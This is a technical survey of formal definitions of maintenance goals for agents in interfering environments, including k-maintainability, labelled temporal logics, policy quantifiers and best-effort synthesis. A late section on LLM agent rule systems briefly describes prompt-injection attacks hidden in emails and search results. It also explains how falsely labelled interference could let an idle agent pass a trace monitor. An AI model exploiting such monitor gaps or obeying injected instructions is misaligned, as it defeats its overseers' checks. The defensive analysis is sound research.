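An obvious objection is that the definition requires no result if the environment never leaves the agent alone for k steps in a row. The agent then k-maintains f even if f stays false forever, so the definition guarantees little to a customer whose inbox stays full.

The complaint is right about results, but the condition still constrains behavior because it applies to every state in the closure, whether or not a window ever comes. In each of those states outside E, the policy must assign an action that lowers the number of undisturbed steps the agent still needs in the worst case. Kb takes such an action twice in every round of its endless cycle, while the idle agent in ⟨3,0⟩ never does. The definition is about what would happen if the environment paused, and people reason the same way when they excuse a cleaner whom the room's users keep sending away.

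A more serious weakness is that the definition measures progress as if nobody will interfere. If the road map is changed so that the environment pushes the agent back to the start instead of into a ditch, the short-road policy does 2-maintain the goal, although the agent may never arrive. The long-road policy has k = 3, and the agent always arrives. Baral and colleagues suggest studying how to find the smallest possible k, but here the worse policy has the smallest k. They would also prefer their robot to avoid an adversary if it can, which k-maintainability does not express. (k,l)-supportability, a generalization from 2000 that allows up to l interruptions within the k steps, distinguishes the two roads.

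The definition also requires only a visit to E, so an agent that itself makes f false can satisfy the definition if it keeps restoring f.

### What the model assumes

The designer picks k, and the definition doesn't specify which values are acceptable. If a policy without memory maintains the goal for some k, it does so within as many steps as there are undesired states, because a policy that returned to the same undesired state undisturbed could loop forever. For the two buffers, this limit is twelve steps, twice the number actually needed. Steps also have no duration. Baral and colleagues suggest an extension in which the agent has to reach E within a given time, and their preliminary work indicates that their results would carry over.

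The agent and the environment never act in the same step, and the agent always sees the whole state. It has no memory, but it needs none as long as it sees the whole state, because the steps that remain depend only on the current state. Seeing the whole state is a strong assumption, and it is the main difference from self-stabilization, an older idea in computer science. In 1974 Edsger Dijkstra described networks of machines in which each machine sees only its own state and its neighbors' states. Such a network is self-stabilizing if, from any state, it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves. Baral and Eiter credit Dijkstra with discovering maintainability first.

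Anish Arora and Mohamed Gouda's 1993 account of fault tolerance comes even closer. As Baral and colleagues present it, a program tolerates a class of faults if there is a wider set of states, containing the legitimate ones, such that neither the program nor the faults can take the system out of the set and the program always gets back from it to a legitimate state. The wider set corresponds to the closure. Researchers on distributed systems arrived at nearly the same definition for their own practical reasons, which is good evidence that it captures something people want. However, they could not assume that each machine can observe the whole system.

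### Policies over grouped states

*Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments* (Saribatur, Baral and Eiter, 2017) relaxes several of these assumptions. In one example, an agent looks for a person in a supermarket. It walks along the aisles, sees only part of the shop, and heads for the person once they come into view. It may never catch a person who keeps moving. *Reactive Policies in Dynamic Environments for Action Languages*, Saribatur's project report on the same work, therefore asks whether the agent succeeds if the person stands still for long enough.

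In the new model, the agent and the environment can act in the same step, and the policy returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions, instead of a single action. The agent may carry out the whole plan or stop early, either because the environment has made the rest of the plan impossible or because a new plan would now reach the main goal if the environment stayed still. Saribatur and colleagues call the states where the agent chooses its next plan checkpoints. They define closure and unfolding over checkpoints, so k counts plans. If every plan has one action and the agent and the environment never act in the same step, the definition is the same as in 2008.

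They also group states to reduce their number. An agent that can't see the person does the same thing wherever the person is, so all those states can form one group, which they call an equalized state. But the group alone doesn't show whether the person has moved, and that information is needed to specify that the environment left the agent alone. So they pair each group with a record of the places where the person could still be. While the person stands still, the record excludes the cells that the agent has already checked, but when the person moves, it has to include the cells the person could have moved to. The policy uses only the group, and the record is used to check the policy.

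Saribatur and colleagues prove that if the grouped system is k-maintainable, the original is too. The converse also requires that, whenever one group can follow another, every state in the later group be a possible successor of some state in the earlier one. Otherwise the grouped system may contain runs that are impossible in the original.

A supermarket of five by nine cells gives k = 9. A smaller example has a sliding door that blocks one row at a time. The agent moves right when it can and otherwise up or down. At worst it walks up to the door, steps down, goes through and steps up again, which gives k = 4. If the door keeps moving into the agent's row, the agent may never get through. Both examples are small, and the emphasis is on checking an existing policy.

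Researchers using other formalisms have also asked for recovery when a condition cannot hold permanently. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) includes "reactive" maintenance goals, which an agent restores whenever something violates them, as when a Mars robot refuels after its fuel has dropped below a threshold. Özkan's doctoral thesis (2023) is on graph transformation systems, which represent states as graphs and changes as rules for rewriting them. Where a system cannot satisfy a safety condition all the time, Özkan asks for fast recovery instead.

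## Second answer: keep temporal logic and record who caused each change

The clean-room proof still allows a more conservative response than a new definition, which is to keep temporal logic and change the model so that each state also records who acted last. Policies A and B then have different traces, so ordinary LTL can distinguish them. Baral and colleagues give a formula that does this, which is nearly right but allows one step too many.

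### The "interfered" formula

Baral and colleagues add a proposition, interfered, which is true in a state that an environment action has just produced and false in a state that the agent's own action has produced. They write Step[k](φ) for φ ∨ ○φ ∨ … ∨ ○ᵏφ, where ○ᵏ stands for k "next" operators in a row. Step[k](φ) therefore means that φ is true now or within k steps. The goal of maintaining f becomes

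□(¬Step[k](interfered) → Step[k](f)),

which simplifies to □ Step[k](interfered ∨ f). At every position, either f or interference must occur within k steps. The formula has to be true of every trace that the agent's policy allows from the starting states.

In the clean room with k = 1, policy B allows a trace on which a user dirties the room and the agent then waits forever. After the agent's first wait, f and interfered both remain false, so the formula is false. Policy A allows no such trace, because the agent's first step in a dirty room cleans it.

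The endless cycle in the two-buffer system no longer makes the policy Kb fail either. Buffer 1 is never empty during the cycle, but every third step is an insertion. With k = 6, an interference is always close enough to make the formula true.

### An extra step after each interference

Baral and colleagues derive their formula from a restatement of k-maintainability in terms of labelled traces. If the actions aᵢ₊₁, …, aᵢ₊ₖ all belong to the agent, at least one of the states sᵢ, …, sᵢ₊ₖ must be in E. These actions produce the states sᵢ₊₁ to sᵢ₊ₖ, so only interference that produces one of those states should excuse the agent. Under the printed formula, interference that produced sᵢ also excuses the agent, even though it happened before these k actions.

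The difference is clearest at k = 0. A policy 0-maintains f only if every state that can arise is in E. Policy A doesn't 0-maintain f, because the room can get dirty. But the printed formula becomes □(interfered ∨ f), which is true under A if the room starts clean, because whenever the room is dirty, a user has just dirtied it or just kept it dirty, and both count as interference.

In general, the printed formula allows the agent k + 1 steps instead of k after each interference. For the two buffers, starting from ⟨0,0⟩, the formula holds for Kb with k = 5, although Kb needs six steps from ⟨3,3⟩. Only an insertion can produce ⟨3,3⟩, so the formula is satisfied there at once. The count starts one step later, in ⟨3,2⟩, where five more steps are enough. If each step takes five seconds, a database designer who used this k to space out requests would leave 25 seconds between them instead of 30.

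To match the definition, interfered has to disappear from the first position and stay in all the others:

□(f ∨ ○(interfered ∨ f) ∨ … ∨ ○ᵏ(interfered ∨ f))

Baral and colleagues don't give this version, but it directly transcribes their restated definition. At k = 0 it reduces to □f, which is what 0-maintainability requires. At k = 1 it is □(f ∨ ○(interfered ∨ f)), which is true under A and false under B. It is also false of a cleaner who needs two steps, sweeping and then mopping, because the floor is still dirty after the first step and nobody has interfered. The printed formula with k = 1 is true of that cleaner.

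Agents that do nothing pose a further problem. Suppose a cleaner has lost the key and cannot act, while the room's users can act at any time. If waiting doesn't count as a step, the environment takes every step, and every state after the first is an interfered one. Both formulas are then true for any k above 0, even though the cleaner cannot clean. Baral and colleagues' dummy step for halted systems doesn't help, because this system never halts. In such cases, their restated definition is not equivalent to the original.

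Counting waiting as a step that the agent takes solves this problem, and the clean-room proof already used this convention. On one trace the cleaner then waits forever in a dirty room, so the corrected formula is false for every k. Under this convention, a policy k-maintains f exactly when the corrected formula is true of all its traces.

### An operator for windows

In 2000, Nakamura and colleagues had instead left the states unchanged and extended the logic to refer to actions. Their model, called a 2-system, keeps the agent's actions and the environment's in two separate sets, and they added an operator □ₖ that uses this division. □ₖf is true at position j of a labelled trace if, for every i ≥ j, f is true in at least one of the states sᵢ₊₁, …, sᵢ₊ₖ whenever the actions aᵢ₊₁, …, aᵢ₊ₖ all belong to the agent.

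□ₖf is equivalent to □(○(interfered ∨ f) ∨ … ∨ ○ᵏ(interfered ∨ f)), so the operator makes the formula shorter but adds no expressive power once the proposition `interfered` is available.

Here the state at the start of the window does not count. That makes □ₖ slightly stricter than k-maintainability, although the paper treats the two as equivalent. Suppose an agent alternately switches a lamp on and off, nobody interferes, and f means that the lamp is on. The agent never needs more than one step to make f true, so it 1-maintains f. But □₁f is false, because every second step switches the lamp off, while □₂f is true. A policy that k-maintains f always satisfies □ₖ₊₁f, so the two never differ by more than one step.

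The table gives the smallest k that works under each version.

| Policy | Definition | Printed formula | Corrected formula | □ₖf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room, policy A, starting clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two buffers, Kb, starting from ⟨0,0⟩ | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Lamp that the agent switches on and off in turn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A designer can use any of these conventions, as long as k follows the same one in the formula and in the rest of the design.

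Nakamura and colleagues also define an operator, □ₖ,ₗ, for (k,l)-supportability, which allows up to l interruptions. With l = 0 it is □ₖ. With l = k it requires f within k steps whatever the environment does, and they state that a set of states is stabilizable exactly when the system stays alive and □ₘ,ₘf holds for some m. One family of operators therefore runs from maintainability to stabilizability. (Labels can also express a weaker goal, that the agent never makes f false itself.)

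### Earlier labels

The idea of labelling steps is older than either paper. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* (Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, 1989) defined a behaviour as a sequence of states "together with attributions for state changes". The label µ marks a change by the system, ε a change by the environment, and λ no change. The paper's aim was to identify specifications that no system can meet because the specifications restrict what the environment does.

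One of their examples requires that a register eventually contain 1. A continual stream of environment actions can stop the system from ever setting the register, much as a flood of requests can keep the inbox from being empty. One remedy they study is to enlarge the specification so that it also permits some behaviours in which the environment keeps the system from acting. This remedy needs the labels, because the states alone don't show whether the system was kept from acting or just did nothing. But it is too narrow to excuse a maintaining agent, because the environment never keeps Kb from acting.

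Two other features of the 1989 model make it awkward for maintenance. The label λ applies whenever the state stays the same, so the model doesn't record that a user is keeping a dirty room dirty unless the state also records that the room is in use. And when an action has several possible outcomes, the implementor may choose which of them to allow, so a robot designer could meet the specification by assuming that the robot's grip never slips. Baral and colleagues point out that a maintaining policy has to cope with all the possible outcomes.

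### Actions inside formulas

Two common approaches bring actions into the formulas themselves. An event-based version of LTL treats the occurrence of an action as a proposition about a position in the trace, so "the environment took the last step" is a basic formula, and interfered is a name for it. Action-based branching logics instead attach the action to an operator. The formula [a]φ is true in a state if φ holds after every a-step from there, and ⟨a⟩φ is true if φ holds after some a-step.

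Let ag stand for any step that the agent's policy selects. A policy 1-maintains f exactly when this formula is true:

A□(f ∨ (⟨ag⟩true ∧ [ag]f))

In every state that can arise, either f holds, or the agent has a step to take and f holds after every possible outcome of that step. For k = 2, a copy of the whole expression after A□ replaces its last f, and each further step adds another copy. The result matches the original definition's unfolding step by step. It also requires no convention about waiting, because ⟨ag⟩true is false for the cleaner who has lost the key.

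A logic with "action" in its name doesn't necessarily have labels of this kind. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) uses TLA, the Temporal Logic of Actions, for systems whose environment neither the system nor its implementor controls. But an action in TLA is a formula that relates the state before a step to the state after it. "The agent cleans" and "a user cleans" relate the same two states of the room, so they are the same TLA action. A TLA specification also needs an extra variable to distinguish them.

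A more recent case involves Golog, a language for programming agents. Its developers had usually assumed that the agent is in full control or takes turns with the environment. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) instead divides the actions into the agent's and the environment's and lets the environment act any number of times in a row. In one motivating example, a robot serves coffee to customers who may order at any moment. At each point, a policy offers a set of actions from which the environment picks one, and the set must include every environment action that is currently possible. The robot therefore cannot choose a policy that works only if nobody orders.

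In this version of Golog, a trace is a sequence of actions, so it always records who acted. The facts about the world follow from the initial situation and the actions so far. But goals are temporal formulas about facts, so a goal that mentions only whether there is coffee on the table has the same truth value whoever put it there. A programmer could let goals distinguish who acted by adding one axiom that makes *interfered* true after every environment action and false after every agent action.

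Hofmann and Claßen write their goals in LTLf, which is LTL for finite traces. On a finite trace, □◇f means only that f is true at the end, so an agent with this maintenance goal could leave the inbox full all day and clear it just before closing. The corrected formula with `interfered` doesn't reduce to a condition on the final state, but it needs a special rule for windows that the end of the trace cuts short.

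### Rule languages for language-model agents

Developers now write temporal rules for agents built on large language models. These agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, such as one that books a flight. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying these agents. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) checks LTL formulas against records of what agents did. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses a first-order version of LTL to evaluate agents, constrain them while they run, and train them. Most of the violations it found concerned the order in which agents called tools.

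Rules about the sequence of steps don't require labels, because the agent takes every step they mention. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a customer service example in which the agent must look up the user and confirm that an order is theirs before retrieving its details. For each tool call, the paper's system, Agent-C, records the tool, its input, the relevant stored data just before the call, and the output. Agent-C raised compliance with such rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

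In the model behind Agent-C, however, only the agent's tool calls change the stored data. If a colleague edits the order between two calls, the trace has no step for the edit, and the next reading returns a different value.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compiles LTL rules into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses its outcome, such as whether a booking succeeds. The system blocks calls that would make compliance impossible and reminds the agent of duties it has not yet met. But the environment can move only in response to a call. If the airline cancels the flight an hour after confirming the booking, the game has no move for the cancellation, and the duty to make a successful booking still counts as met.

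Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) come closest to using labels in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Their system, ContrAgent, separates basic propositions that the agent's actions decide, such as which tool it calls, from those that the environment decides, such as tool results, user input and permissions. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee from the agent, and the system reports which of the two failed. They note that neither Agent-C nor FORGE, another rule system, separates assumptions from guarantees. In customer-service tests with one model, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks it correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%.

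Even here, the division depends on the kind of fact a proposition expresses, not on who caused a particular change. An agent learns that the inbox is empty from the result of a tool call, so that fact counts as the environment's even if the agent has just emptied the inbox. Environment events also have no positions of their own in the trace. A tool result is recorded with the call, new input updates the background information, and "next" means the agent's next action. To express maintenance, a contract would need a proposition such as "a request has arrived since the last call". ContrAgent's tests on user input could supply it if requests arrive as messages to the agent.

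So none of the three systems records who caused each change in the way the interfered formula needs. Even with better labels, they would still check one run at a time, while k-maintainability concerns every run that a policy allows. If the environment takes every step, a diligent agent and an idle one leave the same labelled trace, so a monitor that sees only the trace cannot tell them apart until the environment pauses.

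### Getting the labels right

If the record omits the insertions in the two-buffer system, Kb's endless cycle looks like that of an undisturbed agent that never empties buffer 1, and the formula is false for every k. False reports of interference are more dangerous because they can make the formula true whatever the agent does. With k = 6, even an idle agent passes if one step in every six is falsely labeled as interference. Whoever checks the formula therefore needs labels from a source the agent cannot write to, such as a mail server's log of which account deleted each message. That log cannot distinguish the clerk from the colleague if they share an account.

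With language-model agents, another language model does some of the labelling. Anand and colleagues use one to turn the task description and free-text tool results into the events used in their formulas. If it mislabels a failed booking as a success, the rest of the system will apply its rules correctly to a false record.

ContrAgent avoids this risk by matching text, but its labels can still miss the real cause. Xiao and colleagues tested it on recorded attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or a search result that the agent reads. Their rules treat a value, such as an email address, as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output and the user didn't mention it. This lowered the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 18% steered the agent into a call whose values were all legitimate. Such a call would correctly be labeled as the agent's, even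 though the attacker caused it. Labeling who acted is therefore enough for the inbox and the buffers, where nobody manipulates the agent, but not where the environment can act through the agent.

Simultaneous actions, which Baral and colleagues rule out, also make it unclear how to label a step, and real records are often too coarse to separate actions that happen close together. Suppose the clerk answers one request in the same second as another arrives, so the number of requests stays the same. If the step counts as the clerk's, a diligent clerk whose every answer coincides with a new request fails for every k, even though the labels show no interference. If it counts as interference, then even a harmless simultaneous action, such as someone opening the inbox to read it, excuses the clerk. The modeler has to decide which environment actions are serious enough to close a window, because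 the logic provides no criterion for this.

The effect on the model's size depends on the software. Adding *interfered* at most doubles the model, because each state gets a marked copy for when the environment produced it. But Baral and colleagues examined two existing planning methods that accept LTL goals, and neither could take their model unchanged. One requires the agent and the environment to alternate, and the other allows no environment actions. To use such a method, a modeler has to remove the environment's actions and add their effects to the possible outcomes of the agent's actions.

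After this translation, moving an object from buffer 1 to buffer 2 has a separate outcome for each number of insertions that may follow before the agent acts again. If each buffer has room for n objects, the original system has on the order of n² states and n² arcs, where an arc is a possible step from one state to another. The translated system also has on the order of n² states, but it has at least on the order of n³ arcs. The number of arcs leaving unmarked states rises from 42 to 75 when each buffer has room for three objects, and from 3,660 to 43,680 when each has room for thirty.

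ContrAgent's traces resemble the translated system because whatever happens between two calls appears only in what the agent finds afterwards. ContrAgent avoids the extra arcs by following one run at a time instead of building the whole graph. That approach isn't available to someone who wants to construct a policy or prove that it works in every case.

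## Third answer: quantify over what the agent can do

A labelled trace records what an agent did, but not what else it could have done. Suppose two cleaners wait all day outside a locked, dirty room, and only one has a key. Their labelled traces are the same, and neither k-maintains a clean room, yet only the cleaner with the key has failed to try. On this view, trying depends on the choices open to the agent, so a specification has to refer to those choices.

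A state graph does not include the agent's actions. Zhao (2010), in *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, compares two small domains in which the world can move from s₁ either to s₂, where p is true, or to s₃, where p is false. In the first domain, the agent has a separate action for each move. In the second, it has a single action that may lead to either state. The agent can guarantee p only in the first domain, but every CTL\* formula has the same value in both because the two domains have the same state graph.

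### Between "all paths" and "some path"

Singh argues in *Applying the Mu-Calculus in Planning and Reasoning about Action* that the quantifiers A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path") cannot describe a good choice. A is too strong because a good action usually fails on some of the paths that can follow it, and E is too weak because a bad action may succeed by luck. A description of a good choice must capture the alternation in which the agent picks an action, the environment determines which of its outcomes occurs, and the agent picks again.

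The formula AG EF p does not capture this alternation. It was too weak for the idle clerk because it held just because a colleague could always clear the inbox. Singh objects that it can also be too strong. If A ranges over everything the agent could do, one dead end makes the formula false, even if the agent can easily avoid it.

Singh therefore defines an operator C. Cφ is true in a state if the agent knows of an action that it can perform there and that leads to φ whatever the others do. If the agent sees the whole state, as in the examples here, it knows how to maintain p exactly in the states that satisfy

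νZ (p ∧ CZ).

The symbol ν denotes a greatest fixpoint, here the largest set Z of states in which p is true and some action is certain to keep the world inside Z. One can compute it by starting with all the states and repeatedly removing those in which p is false or from which no action is certain to lead to a state in the remaining set, until there are none left to remove.

Over two steps, the definition requires p ∧ C(p ∧ Cp). In Singh's example, action a leads from the starting state to one of two states, and p is true in both. Action b is safe in the first and action c in the second. A two-step plan is therefore "a, then b or c, depending on where a led". No fixed sequence of actions would work, since the agent has to see the environment's move before choosing b or c. After b or c the world returns to the starting state, so the agent can repeat the plan forever.

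Singh rejects two simpler definitions. An agent that cannot make p false does not necessarily maintain p, because others may be able to make it false. It is also not enough for p to stay true on some path, since the agent may be unable to prevent the other paths.

In the clean room, which has only the states "clean" and "dirty", the fixpoint is empty after two rounds. The first round removes "dirty", and the second removes "clean", because a user can dirty the room whatever the agent does. So the agent does not know how to maintain a clean room in Singh's sense, which requires p never to fail. Singh has a companion notion for achievement, μZ (p ∨ CZ), where μ denotes the least fixpoint. If an action's outcomes exclude what users do, this formula is true of a dirty room, because one cleaning action is enough. But it is true whether the agent follows policy A, which cleans, or policy B, which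 always waits, because C requires only that a suitable action exist, not that the agent take it.

Pistore and Vardi also look for conditions between "all" and "some", but they quantify over outcomes instead of the agent's choices. In their logic, a hostile player A and a friendly player E take turns choosing the outcomes of the agent's actions, each for a finite number of steps. A word such as AE or AEAEAE… gives the order of the turns. They prove that these words produce only eight different conditions, and only three when the goal is to reach a state: strong, weak and strong cyclic plans.

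The word that alternates forever suits maintenance best. With it, □◇f must hold on every run in which the friendly player gets control infinitely often. If insertions count as outcomes, the two-buffer policy Kb satisfies this condition, because the friendly player can hold back insertions until buffer 1 is empty. The idle agent does not satisfy it. In the clean room, however, the friendly player can use its turns to make a user clean, so the condition holds under B as well as A. Both players make the environment's choices, so the condition still depends only on the state graph.

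### Quantifying over the paths of a policy

To judge what an agent does, a logic can refer to its policy. Baral and Zhao do so in π-CTL\* with the quantifiers Aπ and Eπ, while A and E still cover every path that any action could produce. If users' actions are separate from the outcomes of the agent's actions, the policy's paths contain only the agent's own steps:

| Room now | Next state on paths for A and E | Next state on policy paths, policy A | Next state on policy paths, policy B |
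|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean or dirty | clean | clean |
| dirty | clean or dirty | clean | dirty |

The following formula then separates the two policies, although no state carries a label such as *interfered*:

A□ Aπ(f ∨ ○f ∨ … ∨ ○ᵏf)

It requires that from any state the world may reach, the policy alone makes f true within k steps. With k = 1, it is true under A. It is false under B, because the world can reach "dirty" and the only policy path from there stays dirty.

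Baral and Zhao give Aπ□p instead of this formula. They treat maintenance as the opposite of reachability, so maintaining p means never reaching ¬p. An earlier goal language by Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso had separate goals for maintaining p and for trying to maintain it. Baral and Zhao show that both translate to Aπ□p, which they find unintuitive, and they suggest Aπ□Eπ□p for trying. That formula does not distinguish the two policies in the clean room. If the room starts clean, it is true under both, because the policy's own paths never include a user who dirties the room. If the room starts dirty, it is false under both, because □f fails in the first state.

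The formula with A□ in front takes the users into account, but it is too strict to match k-maintainability, which considers only the states in the closure. A ranges over everything the agent could do, including actions that its policy never selects.

The two-buffer example shows the difference. The cautious policy, which processes whatever is in buffer 2 before moving anything there, 6-maintains an empty buffer 1 from ⟨0,0⟩. It never lets both buffers fill up, but another policy could, so A□ also covers ⟨3,3⟩. From there the cautious policy needs eight steps: three to clear buffer 2, then three moves with two more rounds of processing between them. The formula is false for k = 6 and true only when k is at least 8.

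In the road map with the ditch, no k is large enough to make the formula true, even for an agent on the long road. The agent could have taken the short road and ended up in the ditch, and no policy leads out of the ditch. One avoidable trap therefore makes the formula false of every policy. Singh raised a similar objection to AG EF p.

The remedy is to add a third kind of path, which combines the policy's steps with the environment's. The formula expresses k-maintainability exactly if the first quantifier ranges over these combined paths, the second still ranges over the policy's own paths, and waiting counts as a step. This approach uses separate relations for the agent's actions and for exogenous actions, each with its own quantifiers, which Baral and Zhao list as future work.

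### "There is a policy"

π-CTL\* still cannot express a comparison between a policy and its alternatives. Baral and Zhao proved this in 2006 using two domains with only the states s₁ and s₂. In both, the agent's policy uses action a₂, which may or may not lead to s₂, where p is true. Only one domain also has an action a₁ that always leads to s₂. No π-CTL\* formula about this agent distinguishes the two domains.

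Adding a₁ makes no difference to A and E, because it creates no new transition, or to Aπ and Eπ, because the policy never uses it. So no formula of π-CTL\* can express the goal of guaranteeing p if possible and otherwise keeping it reachable. An agent that relies on a₂ meets this goal only where a₁ is missing.

Zhao later removed the proof's appeal to intuition by defining a goal as a function that takes a domain and a starting state and returns the acceptable sets of traces. A set of traces may then be acceptable in one domain but not in another, as "doing one's best" requires.

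To express such goals, Baral and Zhao extend the logic to P-CTL\*, with the quantifiers EP ("there is a policy") and AP ("for all policies"). EP φ is true in a state if some policy, followed from there, makes φ true. A formula that begins with EP does not constrain the agent's actual policy, so it cannot serve as a goal by itself. It is useful as a condition inside a goal, such as one that requires the agent's policy to achieve φ if some policy could.

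Their main example has five states, and p is true only in s₄. The agent starts in s₁ and can always choose to stay where it is. Its other actions are:

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | s₂, s₃ or s₅ |
| s₁ | a₆ | s₅ |
| s₂ | a₂ | s₄ |
| s₂ | a₅ | s₂ or s₄ |
| s₃ | a₃ | s₃ or s₄ |
| s₃ | a₄ | s₄ or s₅ |

There is no way from s₅ to s₄. The best the agent can do is to take a₁ and hope, then use a₂ in s₂, which is certain to work, or a₃ in s₃, which it can repeat until it works. Baral and Zhao express this with three conditional goals:

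- **Weak:** Aπ□(EP Eπ◇p → Eπ◇p). Wherever some policy could possibly reach p, the agent's policy possibly reaches it.
- **Strong cyclic:** Aπ□(EP Aπ□Eπ◇p → Aπ□Eπ◇p). Wherever some policy could keep p reachable throughout, the agent's policy does.
- **Strong:** Aπ□(EP Aπ◇p → Aπ◇p). Wherever some policy could guarantee p, the agent's policy guarantees it.

They compare five policies:

| Policy | In s₁ | In s₂ | In s₃ | Weak | Strong cyclic | Strong |
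|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | true | true | true |
| π₂ | a₁ | a₂ | a₄ | true | false | true |
| π₃ | a₁ | a₅ | a₃ | true | true | false |
| π₄ | a₁ | a₅ | a₄ | true | false | false |
| π₅ | a₆ | – | – | false | true | true |

Only π₁ satisfies all three, and Baral and Zhao propose the conjunction of the three as a formal version of trying one's best to reach p. They need the weak goal to rule out π₅ (last row), which gives up at once by going to s₅. No policy can guarantee anything from s₁ or s₅, so π₅ satisfies both stricter conditionals by default.

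P-CTL\* can also require an agent to keep an option it may never use. For example, it can require a robot travelling to a destination to stay in places from which some policy guarantees that it reaches a charging station. Another of Baral and Zhao's goals is to maintain p if some policy can guarantee it, and otherwise to fall back on maintaining q until p becomes true. For the room, q might be that a warning sign is up at the door. "Until" requires p to become true eventually, so the fallback fails for the same reason as □◇f if some paths include users who never leave.

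Whether P-CTL\* separates the clean-room policies depends on the first quantifier. If the room starts clean, the strong goal, with f in place of p, is true under both A and B because the policy's own paths never reach "dirty". If the room starts dirty, the goal is true under A and false under B. With A□ in place of Aπ□, the goal separates the policies whether the room starts clean or dirty. The condition "if some policy could" also solves the problem of the ditch, since no policy could get out.

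The modified goal accepts too many policies. On the road map, it is true of the long-road policy, but also of the short-road policy, which reaches the destination if nobody interferes and has nothing more required of it in the ditch. An agent can therefore satisfy a conditional goal while risking a state in which it can do nothing. The definition of k-maintainability rules out the short-road policy because the ditch is in that policy's closure.

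What counts as an agent's best also depends on which policies it can follow. Zhao describes an agent that has to reach p and then q, and must pass through the same state twice, taking a different action each time. No policy without memory can do that, so "there is a policy" is false if policies map single states to actions and true if they map histories to actions. An agent with memory therefore has to meet a higher standard. Zhao accepts that, when two agents are told to try their best, one may have to succeed while the other may be allowed to do nothing.

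### Strategies against the environment

Baral and Zhao found that Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman had proposed quantifying over policies before 2006, for games in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). The standard account of ATL appeared in 2002. An ATL formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩φ is true if the agent has a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other players do. A strategy is a policy that may depend on the history so far. Later researchers have used similar logics for agent programs with reactive maintenance goals.

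In ATL, the players' moves together determine the next state, so an action with an uncertain outcome needs a second player whose move determines the outcome. In Zhao's translation of the five-state example, the agent's action a₁ leads to an extra state where the second player has three moves, leading to s₂, s₃ and s₅. The translation keeps the alternation that Singh wanted, but Baral and Zhao doubt that ATL corresponds exactly to P-CTL\*, which distinguishes all the paths in a domain from those that follow some policy. They argue that ATL does not make this distinction.

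ATL expresses what an agent can bring about, not whether it does so. In the clean room, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩□◇f is false because users can keep the room dirty forever, whether the agent follows A or B. If a modeler builds the policy into the game, so that the agent has no other moves, every ATL formula about "clean" and "dirty" still has the same value under both policies, because the users alone decide whether the room is clean next. Under A, they can make a dirty room clean by doing nothing and keep it dirty by using it. Under B, they can make it clean by cleaning it and keep it dirty by doing nothing.

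An extension called CATL can distinguish policy A from policy B. It adds an operator for what would be true if a given player committed to a given strategy. Applying the operator twice lets us state that a dirty room would become clean if the users committed to doing nothing and the agent committed to policy A. The same statement about B is false. This is close to the idea behind k-maintainability, which also depends on what would happen under a policy if the environment paused.

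### Best-effort strategies

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a strategy that meets a goal in every permitted environment. If no such strategy exists, the usual algorithms return nothing. In *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021), Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin look instead for a strategy that never needlessly gives up a chance of success.

Their definition compares strategies by the environments in which they succeed. An environment here is a strategy too, and may react to everything the agent has done. Strategy σ₁ dominates σ₂ for a goal if σ₁ succeeds in every environment where σ₂ does. The dominance is strict if σ₁ also succeeds in at least one environment where σ₂ fails. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it. Earlier work showed that a best-effort strategy always exists, and Aminof and colleagues prove that finding one has the same worst-case complexity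 as ordinary synthesis. If some strategy guarantees the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that guarantee it.

An equivalent definition is easier to apply. A history is winning if the agent can still guarantee the goal, losing if the goal cannot be achieved even with the environment's help, and pending otherwise. A strategy is best-effort if it guarantees the goal after every winning history and leaves some chance of success after every pending one. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that such a strategy adapts by enforcing a goal from the moment the environment's cooperation makes it enforceable.

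By this test, both π₁ and π₂ are best-effort in the five-state example. They differ only in s₃, where π₁ can retry but π₂ tries once and may end in s₅. π₁ does not dominate π₂, even though retrying seems clearly better, because π₂ succeeds and π₁ fails in an environment where a₃ always fails and a₄ works. Baral and Zhao's strong cyclic goal excludes π₂ because π₂ can leave the agent with no chance to try again. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) explain in *FONDANT* that strong cyclic policies are relevant if the environment is fair, whereas best-effort policies do not need that assumption.

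In the clean room, the same feature makes policy B best-effort for the goal □◇f, even though B never cleans. Every history is pending, because users can always keep the room dirty or clean it themselves, and under B they may still clean it. A user might clean the room regularly until the agent first cleans, then keep it dirty forever. With this user, B meets the goal and A does not, so A does not dominate B. No other strategy strictly dominates B either, because a user could clean regularly while the agent follows B and keep the room dirty forever once it departs from B.

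Best effort does give the expected result for the two buffers. The idle agent is not best-effort there, because from ⟨3,0⟩ it makes the goal impossible, whereas an active agent could still succeed if the insertions stopped. Kb could still succeed in that case from every state. The test detects idleness only where nobody else can do the agent's work.

Later research has extended the idea without changing this result. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) adapts it to planning domains and uses their structure to make synthesis faster. FONDANT, the 2026 planner, follows a policy that guarantees success where one exists, and otherwise a policy that may succeed. Where success is impossible, it takes any action. It supports only goals of reaching a state, so it cannot handle □◇f.

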